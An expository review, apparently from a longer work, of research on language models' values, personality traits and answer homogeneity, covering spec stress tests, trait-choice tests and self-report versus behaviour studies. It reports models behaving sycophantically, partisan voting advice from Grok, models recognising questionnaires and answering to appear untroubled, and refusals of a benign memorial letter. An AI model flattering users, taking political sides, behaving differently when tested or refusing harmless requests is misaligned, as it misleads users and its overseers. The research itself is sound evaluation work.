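The outcomes in these studies are abstract, and few users ask an assistant to rank states of the world. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used requests that a user might make. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Claude. For each pair, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3 wrote a request that set the two values against each other, and two variants in which the user strongly favoured one side. In one request, the user wants a paragraph for the board promising that a move to the cloud "will definitely save us 50% on IT costs", without caveats.

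This produced over 410,000 usable scenarios, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct. The twelve models that answered them were five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Developers have since released newer versions of most of them.

To score the answers, the researchers first had Claude 4 Opus write seven strategies for each value in each scenario, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme favour (6). They then used a judging prompt to match each answer to the closest strategy on both scales. For each value, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores, and they took the larger of the two standard deviations as the disagreement score. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 2 and six score 5.

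More than 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict, so these counts do not measure how often assistants disagree in everyday use.

### How assistants can agree on values and still disagree on answers

In one scenario, a user asks about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One OpenAI model's answer stressed social equity, while another model's answer put market considerations first, though both models would presumably rate fairness and a healthy business as important.

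Suppose that assistant P values fairness at 5.9 on a six-point scale and business success at 5.6, while Q values fairness at 5.6 and business success at 5.9. Both would round to 6, the top of the scale, on both questionnaire items, so their profiles would be identical. In the pricing case, one answer mainly serves fairness and the other mainly serves the business, so the choice depends on the difference of 0.3. If each value has a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula from *Utility Engineering* implies that P recommends the fairer price 98% of the time and Q only 2%.

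Two assistants with the same priorities could still give different answers. They might make different factual assumptions, for example about whether lower prices in poor regions would also bring in more revenue, or differ in how readily they take sides. The stress test measures only which way an answer leans, so its scores can't distinguish these explanations from a difference in priorities.

### Disagreement and violations of the specification

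Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the answers of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, which sets out how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether an answer was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority decided. The researchers flagged an answer if the verdict was non-compliant or ambiguous. They took 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups.

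| Result for the five OpenAI models | All scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The paper's headline figure, that violations are 5 to 13 times more common where models disagree, refers to the last row, the cases in which all five models break the rules at once. The lower end compares 5.1% with 1.1%. The upper end comes from grouping scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, with the rate rising from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest.

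If five models give five different answers, one would expect at least one of them to comply with the specification. When all five fail, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues take this as a sign that the specification contradicts itself or leaves something unclear. For example, one of its principles tells models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict risky information, so a model violates the specification whether it helps or refuses.

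Disagreement among the judges weakens this argument. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and the share of all-five failures in the highest group rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer. Some requests may be hard to judge. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size depends heavily on the counting rule.

All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under OpenAI's specification they should present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Agreement between models from one developer therefore doesn't prove that they follow its published rules.

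### Which values each developer's models favoured

For high-disagreement scenarios, Claude 4 Opus listed the values each model expressed more distinctively than the others, and the researchers sorted these into 26 categories. Claude models most often showed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and professional or technical excellence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 more often showed emotional depth and critical thinking. Models from the same developer tended to express the same values in the same scenarios, but Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no such link.

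These two models were also the most frequent outliers, meaning their scores were far from those of at least nine of the other eleven. Grok 4 differed because it tended to comply where others held back, as when it told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, while Claude models tended to apply stricter moral standards. When a user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their late father, three Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined to write as him and offered sympathy instead.

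The method probably exaggerates the differences, since the judge had to look for what set each model apart. Claude also had an unusually large role, because the list of values came from Claude's conversations and a Claude model judged which values each model expressed. Google and xAI each had only one model in the test, so a preference of Gemini 2.5 Pro may not extend to Google's other models. The contrast between Claude and OpenAI's models is better supported because it appears across five Claude models and five OpenAI models.

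Models did not divide clearly by developer on business effectiveness, personal wellbeing or social equity, but individual models differed, with some showing a value 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suspect that developers pay less attention to these values when they train a model's character.

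## Traits shown in conversation, and the differences questionnaires miss

Assistants can endorse the same values and still give different advice, and they may also describe their personalities the same way but behave differently in conversation. A questionnaire records how an assistant describes itself. Researchers can instead give it ordinary requests and have people or another model judge the traits its answers show.

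### How the trait-choice test works

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed such a test because earlier studies had found only a weak link between assistants' self-reports and how people perceive them. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, used a slightly modified version to compare nine assistants, each from a different developer.

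In each trial of this trait-choice test, the software draws two traits at random from a list of 144, for example "poetic" and "structured". A system prompt tells the model to choose one and adopt it for the whole conversation without revealing its choice. The model then answers a user's request, and a second model, the judge, decides which of the two traits the answer shows. In the original version, the requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

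Krishna and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air as the judge. They wanted a base model because they expected it to be less biased, but they concede that models with no further training are hard to find. They excluded tuned GLM models from the comparison because a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Each assistant went through 10,256 trials, close to the 10,296 possible pairs of traits, so each trait came up about 142 times per model.

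The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If traits A and B have ratings a and b, the usual formula for the probability that the model picks A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

After each trial, the chosen trait gains K(1 − P) points, where K is the maximum gain, set in advance, and P is the probability the formula gave to that choice. The other trait loses the same number, so the average rating never changes. Suppose "patient" has 1,100 points and "playful" has 1,000. The formula expects the model to pick "patient" 64% of the time, so "patient" gains 0.36K if the model picks it and loses 0.64K if not. The ratings show which traits a model prefers to others, but not how strongly it expresses any of them.

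### What nine assistants chose

The assistants ranked the traits in broadly similar orders. The rank correlation between two models ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 across the 36 pairs and averaged 0.76. With 144 traits, a rank correlation of ρ means that the root-mean-square difference between two models' rankings of a trait is √((1 − ρ) × 3,456) places. The table applies this formula to the published correlations.

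| Models compared | Rank correlation | Typical gap in a trait's rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | 0.906 | 18 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.831 | 24 |
| Average of the 36 pairs | 0.763 | 29 |
| Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini | 0.636 | 35 |
| Two unrelated rankings | 0 | 59 |

Maiya and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.44 among three small open models, which rose to 0.87 after the researchers trained all three towards the same written characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are slightly more alike than the three models were after that training, although different companies trained them. The comparison is rough because small models may choose less consistently, which would lower the 0.44.

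The assistants agreed most on the traits they chose most often. Six of the nine ranked "structured" first, and the others put it second, sixth and ninth. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models averaged 9.2 places for the top 20 traits, 22.5 for those ranked 51 to 100, and 15.7 for those at the bottom. Every model placed "foolish" and "sycophantic" among its last 15. The models disagreed most about stylistic traits, such as "poetic" (36.8), "contemplative" (34.9) and "playful" (31.1). Krishna and colleagues think these middle traits give each model its own personality.

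Part of this pattern comes from using ranks. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 points, so that most traits are close together in the middle. A difference of 50 points then moves a middle trait by 19 places, but a trait two standard deviations out by only two to four. Models that differed by the same number of points on every trait would therefore seem to agree at the ends and disagree in the middle. Chance adds to this. With 142 trials, a middle trait's rating has a standard error of about 29 points, or 11 places on the same curve. But neither effect is large enough to explain "poetic", because nine random rankings would give a standard deviation of about 40 places.

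Krishna and colleagues also grouped some traits as assistant-like ("precise", "methodical", "factual") and others as creative ("imaginative", "playful", "humorous"). All nine models preferred the assistant-like ones. GPT-5.1 gave the creative traits the lowest average rating, 757, where 1,000 is neutral. On the usual Elo scale, it would pick a creative trait over a neutral one about 20% of the time.

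Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral rated creative traits closer to 1,000, and the researchers call them more creative. But these models may just have weaker preferences. Models with higher creative ratings also tended to have all their ratings bunched around 1,000 (ρ = 0.87), as one would expect if a model chose almost at random or if the judge couldn't tell what it had chosen.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

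On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users complained that the new model's personality was colder and more mechanical. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same test and compared it with GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5.

"Poetic" fell furthest, from 29th to 124th. "Idealistic" dropped 62 places, "nostalgic" 52 and "enthusiastic" 47. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th, "conservative" climbed 61 places, and "structured" went from ninth to first. These changes fit the complaints well, although nobody asked the users which traits they missed.

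Still, the two models' rankings correlate at 0.831, above the average for models from different companies. A few traits can change a lot without lowering the correlation much, because it covers all 144. The 95-place drop of "poetic" accounts for only about 11% of the total squared difference between the rankings. On this test, GPT-5.1's ranking was closer to that of a competitor's model, Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.906), than to that of its own predecessor, GPT-4o. That would suggest convergence over time if GPT-4o had been further from Claude, but the published correlations don't include that pair.

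OpenAI intended some of the change. Krishna and colleagues cite the company's own tests, in which the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Users who disliked flattery and users who liked a warm, expressive assistant were probably judging the same update.

### Limits of the trait-choice test

The test measures which of two labels a model chooses when a system prompt offers both, but most users' conversations don't include such a choice. Avoiding the questionnaire format also doesn't remove the bias toward traits that make a good impression. "Sycophantic" and "foolish" name faults, so a model could flatter its users constantly and still never choose "sycophantic" from a pair.

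Using a single judge for all the models could exaggerate their similarity. If GLM 4.5 Air tends to call any tidy answer "structured", it will do so for all nine assistants, making their rankings more alike. A set of mostly practical requests could also raise such traits in every ranking, because a good answer to a question about a spreadsheet looks structured whether the model chose "structured" or "playful".

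Maiya and colleagues wrote the trait list by hand and don't claim it is comprehensive. It contains near-synonyms such as "systematic", "methodical", "structured" and "analytical". A model that prefers orderly answers will rank all of these highly, so one shared preference enters the correlation several times. A list with fewer words for orderliness and more for humour might well give a lower average correlation.

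To save money, Krishna and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.5. They expect the results to carry over because models of one family tend to have similar capabilities and errors. But models of one family can still differ in personality, as the two Gemini 2.5 models in Shao and colleagues' survey did. Each conversation was also only one exchange long, and the researchers note that a model's personality can change as a conversation goes on.

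Repeating the whole test with each model would show how much of the disagreement between models is noise. If a model's two rankings correlated at only 0.90, the test couldn't distinguish Claude Haiku 4.5 from GPT-5.1, whose rankings correlate at 0.906.

### Whether questionnaire scores predict conduct

Han and colleagues compared self-reports with behaviour in twelve instruction-tuned models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered questionnaires, then did four kinds of task adapted from psychology.

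The four tasks gave five outcomes. To measure risk-taking, researchers had the model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched. The social bias test had the model match names typical of different social groups with good or bad words. For honesty, the model answered factual questions, half of them altered to include invented things, and rated its confidence twice. This task measured both how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy and how consistent its two ratings were.

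Han and colleagues used studies of people to predict the direction in which each trait should affect each outcome. For example, agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic. About 24% of the links between traits and outcomes were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected if traits and behaviour were unrelated, so self-descriptions seem to have some connection with behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction found in people, where guessing would give 50%, so the scores are useless for forecasting behaviour.

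The larger models did somewhat better. The share of links that ran in the same direction as in humans was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the last was clearly above chance. Han and colleagues estimated the links separately for each model, using its runs at different temperatures and with different system prompts, so their analysis shows whether a model is more sycophantic in the runs where it describes itself as more agreeable. It can reveal little about an assistant whose score hardly varies, and it doesn't show whether the more agreeable of two assistants flatters more.

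Han and colleagues also instructed the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently across three wordings of the instruction. Telling the models to be self-controlled raised their self-regulation scores but did not reliably change how much risk they took.

In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether the Big Five was simply the wrong questionnaire. Even among people, correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. The researchers compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about one action in one situation, such as whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. Eleven models answered both sets of questions and did the tasks.

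When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The correlation averaged 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. For the Big Five, it was 0.07 at best. Only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait showed a significant correlation, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

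The results changed when the researchers put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The correlation between answers and behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models described their sycophancy fairly consistently in the two settings (0.59), but their actual sycophancy in one was unrelated to that in the other (−0.02). Seeing the questions had evidently changed how the models behaved. The researchers therefore advise anyone predicting deployed behaviour to ask the questions and test the behaviour in separate conversations.

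These correlations, too, are within single models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares different models directly. Each model answered 20 ordinary requests five times, which gave 2,500 answers. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers, and three models rated all 2,500, on the same five traits that the self-report questionnaire measures. The correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings averaged 0.09. Given the noise in the human ratings, the highest correlation one could expect was between 0.55 and 0.78, so noise can't explain a figure this low.

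Models' self-reports came closest to matching their behavior on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, but the self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). The mismatch remained even though the questionnaire items covered things assistants actually do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap in the advice assistants give. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Twenty-five models answered in their own words, and a judge model matched each answer to one of the two. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but in dilemmas where people disagreed, most recommended the impulsive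 action more than half the time.

### Where assistants with similar scores behave differently

Taubenfeld and colleagues' results are also the best evidence that assistants behave alike. For each dilemma, they took one answer from each of ten models from different families and measured the share on the more popular side. This share never averaged below 83%, even for dilemmas that split people evenly. If the models had chosen at random, it would have averaged 62%, because one side usually gets more answers by chance. The prompt told the models to recommend a single action, so the results don't reflect any differences in how readily they hedge or decline to take sides. Models disagreed far more on the deliberately divisive requests in Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' stress test.

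Assistants differ noticeably in caution, but their self-reports give little sign of it. In the study with 2,500 rated answers, people's ratings were more reliable for guardedness (a tendency to be careful and to refuse ambiguous requests) than for any other trait, so the models really did differ. The correlation between these ratings and the self-reports was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports put it about two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports put it slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

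Models also differ in what makes them sycophantic. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and tasks in one conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 235B were similarly consistent, with correlations between self-report and behaviour of 0.75 and 0.72 across the tasks. In separate conversations, Claude's correlation was still 0.65, but Qwen's was −0.14. On the sycophancy task, Qwen's behaviour in one setting was nearly the reverse of its behaviour in the other (−0.96). Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved similarly.

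The largest differences in conduct appeared when chat assistants were treated as psychotherapy clients, a setting most tests don't include. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) held therapy sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for up to four weeks. They asked about the models' early years, fears and relationships, and reassured them as a therapist would. The models then filled in Big Five, anxiety, depression and other questionnaires in character as the client.

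On the Big Five, all three were open and agreeable with fairly low neuroticism, matching the shared profile, though Grok was much more extraverted. Their answers on distress differed far more. The table shows their scores on a seven-question anxiety test that runs from 0 to 21, where 10 or more suggests at least moderate anxiety in a person.

| Assistant | One question per prompt | Whole questionnaire in one prompt |
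| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |

When shown a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and gave answers that indicated no problems, but Gemini did not. Gemini described its training as a childhood with strict parents and said it constantly feared making mistakes. Grok told a milder story of frustration with its constraints, and ChatGPT talked mostly about its users.

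Khadangi and colleagues argue that this goes beyond role play, because Grok and Gemini returned to the same few "memories" across dozens of questions. That seems a weak reason, since the researchers had cast the models as clients and a competent actor keeps a character's history consistent. Low neuroticism alongside high anxiety would also be odd in a person. The sessions do show that assistants with similar Big Five scores can play the same part very differently.

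Claude refused to play the role. It said that it had no feelings or inner experiences to report, turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing, and declined to answer the questionnaires as a description of its inner life. Yet the Claude models in Shao and colleagues' survey, which were told to answer as an AI, rated nearly every item. Whether Claude accepts a personality test therefore depends on the role it is asked to take.

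A single assistant can also differ between versions and languages. Anthropic researchers analysed 309,815 real conversations from two weeks in May 2026 in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The conversations covered Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages, with about 5,000 for each combination of model and language, according to The Indian Express' *Claude is warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in English*. The researchers labelled which of 339 values Claude expressed in each conversation, then summarised the values that tended to occur together as four scales: warmth against rigour, deference against caution, depth against brevity, and candour against execution.

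Claude's position on the scale from warmth to rigour varied most across languages. Its answers were warmer in Hindi and Arabic and more rigorous in English and Russian, while deference and depth stayed mostly stable. Anthropic can't yet tell whether these differences are a flaw or a sensible adaptation, because Claude's training data is uneven across languages and conversational norms differ. The three models also differed systematically from one another. Anthropic notes that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training, among other decisions.

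The Decoder reports that the four scales capture about 15% of the variation that remains after allowing for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, also assigned the value labels. Digital Trends treats the study as confirming the small language shifts that the Chinese researchers found with the Big Five Inventory-2. The two studies agree only loosely, because the Chinese study did not include Claude and Anthropic's included only Claude.

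### Comparing and monitoring models by their scores

Trait scores are not good evidence of whether a new version of a model still behaves like the old one, though companies and regulators might want to use them for this because questionnaires are cheap and quick. Kocielnik and colleagues' results for sycophancy show that conduct is not necessarily unchanged when a score is. A changed score is not good evidence of changed conduct either, since Han and colleagues could raise agreeableness scores without reliably changing sycophancy.

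The traits that make up the shared profile are a poor basis for comparing assistants. Nearly all assistants are orderly and polite, so a test of those traits will show little difference among a new version, the old one and their competitors. "Structured" moved only eight places between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, while "poetic" moved 95. A better comparison would include traits on which models are known to differ, such as caution, expressiveness and verbosity, and situations that bring out differences, including long conversations, emotional topics, several languages and users who push back.

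Measuring conduct takes more data than a questionnaire does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sycophantic answers from 14.5% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, a monitor needs about 200 answers from each version of the assistant. Detecting a fall from 6% to 4% takes about 1,900 from each. Harmful behaviour is often rarer than that, so using requests that tend to provoke it is more efficient than sampling everyday ones, though the result doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

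Using another model as the judge makes such ratings affordable, but people should check a sample of them. In the study with 2,500 rated answers, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness (how well they adapt to and engage with a request) correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A monitor who relied on judge models alone would have concluded that self-reports worked fairly well. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and may not hold up, since the study covered only 25 models, but having people rate a few hundred answers is an inexpensive way to check.

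Results should also include refusals, because leaving out an assistant that declines to take part, as Claude did in the therapy sessions, makes the group look more alike than it is.

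## Where in training the likeness arises

Krishna and colleagues suggested that the nine assistants they studied rank traits alike because of shared raters or shared pretraining text, but they tested neither explanation. If preference training produces the likeness, models should differ before that stage and resemble one another after it. If pretraining produces it, base models should already have similar tendencies, and later training should only make them more apparent.

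The obvious way to check where the likeness arises would be to give trait tests to models from several developers at every stage of training. In the closest experiments, researchers instead ask many models an open-ended question and measure how similar the answers are.

### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 such questions from real conversations with chatbots, including requests for a motto and for a metaphor about time. The researchers tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and collected 50 answers per question from each. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same question were nearly as alike,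 averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the two models. Answers to different questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

That last comparison makes the effect look bigger than it is, because two answers to the same question share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs from one model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so pairs from one model still passed that threshold two to three times as often. But the lowest averages between different models, around 0.71, are about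 what one would expect from answers that share only the question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example, the report by Jiang and colleagues that metaphors for time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. When a language model labelled the images in the original answers, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be matching human habit. Neither study has a usable sample of human answers for comparison.

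*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models with people on a simpler task, without embeddings. It asked 105 models for one word in each of 96 categories ("Name a tree"), normally eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 categories, psychologists had already recorded which example people give first. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, against 36% of people's. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't exact, because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could.

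Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it is given the answers of all the other models:

s = −log₂((n + 1) / (N + V))

Here n is how often the other models gave that answer, N is the number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of distinct answers. If the other models named 20 different trees in 800 answers, and 759 of those answers were oak, then oak scores 0.11 bits and a tree that nobody else named scores about 9.7. A model's score is its average over all its answers, and each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score (1.00) and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest (5.30). Models that hobbyists and small companies tuned for a particular character averaged 2.50, compared with 1.54 for models from the large American developers. This suggests that developers' later training matters, although the two groups also differ in size and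 age.

### Similarity after each stage of tuning

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) looked for the stage of training at which the similarity appears. It used two open suites from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes a version of each model after every stage. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, while the institute pretrained Olmo 3 itself. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Fortier and colleagues put the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind* to each version, collected 50 answers per question, and averaged the similarity between answers from the same model.

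| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that most of the similarity is in place before preference training begins. The questions that drew the most uniform answers after supervised fine-tuning stayed the most uniform later, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

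The conclusion that later stages added little looks true for the Olmo models but doubtful for the Tülu models. Schaeffer and colleagues' median for answers with different ideas, 0.70 to 0.72, comes from the same embedding model and half of the same questions, so it can serve as a rough floor. If the floor is 0.72, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 63% of the final excess over it in the smaller Olmo model and 79% in the larger one. It accounts for 13% in the larger Tülu model and none in the smaller one, where nearly all of the excess arrives with preference optimisation. These percentages are crude because the floor is a median from other models.

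The fine-tuning data may explain the difference. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three lines of training from the same Olmo 3 base model, measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed across 15 tasks. The percentages in the table are shares of the base model's diversity.

| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
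| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning examples from two other models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Examples from many sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The first two lines used the same methods in the same order and ended with nearly the same result, but the second lost much more at the preference stage. The two are not fully independent, because the second started from the first's fine-tuned model. Some of the loss was also desirable. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

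These figures all describe how alike one model's answers are. Parikh's score measures distance from other developers' models, so it fits the question better. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model went from 5.88 bits as a base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 2.18 and 2.15. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model went from 8.69 to 5.62, then rose slightly to 5.75 and 5.92, moving away from the other models. In Fortier and colleagues' test, preference optimisation had made the Tülu model's longer answers much more alike. The tasks differ, but a model can evidently become more uniform without moving closer to other developers' models.

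The first step is large partly because base models are bad at answering. Parikh sampled them as raw text completions, which inflates their scores.

### What an added example can change

Fortier and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning creates the similarity or only reveals it. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they were watching for. The tuned model still clearly favoured one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. The examples had taught it the format, so the choice of image most likely came from pretraining.

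Next they added a single metaphor for each topic, in four separate training runs. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image, when added, appeared in only 1% to 12%. The fourth run used food, with time as a sandwich and hope as ice cream, and the model never adopted these images. Averaged over the five topics, the favourite image's share rose from 39% to 69% when an example of it was added, and fell to 32% when the food example was added. Full fine-tuning gave similar results to training only a small set of added parameters.

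From this they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their own follow-up weakens the claim that it cannot introduce one, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times. Seven copies make up about 0.7% of a training set of that size. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is heavy exposure, since models converge on many questions that never occur in their tuning data. That seems right for metaphors about time, but it is much less clear for anything that occurs throughout the data.

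### What base models already favour

The same researchers also tested three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. With a plain prompt, the metaphors varied widely. They became much more alike when the prompt first listed three familiar metaphors, and most alike when it opened with "Sure! Happy to help." Under that opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. Although the models come from different developers, all three favoured a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language. They disagreed on nostalgia and hope.

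Part of the likeness comes from the prompt. In one check, "river" made up 82% of the answers after three common metaphors and 27% after three less conventional ones. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help" is also typical of chatbots. Recent base models were trained on a good deal of chatbot output, so after such an opening they may be imitating existing assistants. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this of Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge. If so, pretraining and preference training are compatible explanations, since the preferences of earlier raters would reach new models through the web.

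Parikh avoided prompting for a full answer by comparing the probabilities that a base model gave to about six of the most common answers in each category. The answer most popular among the 105 models had the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, where chance would give 17%. This is the best evidence that the shared favourites predate tuning. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, but it did raise the average probability of the popular answer from 0.44 to 0.58. Word frequency doesn't explain the favourites. Among the answers the models gave, the favourite was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in ordinary text than "carrot", yet it was only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named.

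Models trained from the same base can differ in how conventional they are. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model but scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, and their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. The gap narrowed when the software always chose the most likely word, so the later training mostly widened the range of answers V3.2 would give.

### From answers to personality

Fortier and colleagues measured how similar one model's answers are in meaning, but the shared profile concerns personality traits that models from different developers have in common. A model could give fifty near-identical answers and be either warm or curt in all of them. Parikh's study compares models from different developers, but its one-word answers don't convey tone.

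The difference between an image and a manner matters most for the sandwich experiment, which is weak evidence that supervised fine-tuning can't introduce a personality. A fine-tuning set may contain no metaphor about time, but nearly every answer in it has a tone. If seven examples can teach a model an image it would never have produced, hundreds of thousands of patient, orderly answers should be able to teach it a manner.

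Who wrote those answers also matters. The first Olmo 3 line in the table above was trained on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the second partly on outputs from OpenAI's GPT models. Developers who train on the outputs of one another's assistants could give their own a similar manner without sharing raters or web text.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how each stage of training affects a model's values. It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on one of two public datasets and tracked the stance of their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration. One dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share peaked within the first tenth of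 training. Training on the other dataset, Alpaca, raised neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. The two versions of the model had the same pretraining, so the difference came from the fine-tuning data.

Preference training on two popular datasets changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although support for action on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points with two of the three training methods. They attribute the weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in length, tone and style, and seldom in stance. When the researchers wrote pairs with opposing stances, direct preference optimisation shifted the models considerably, especially towards stances they already favoured. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, hardly shifted them, because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model.

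Preference training probably matters more for personality traits than for values. The judge in a trait-choice test relies on tone and style, so training data that leave a model's opinions unchanged could still make it warmer or more orderly.

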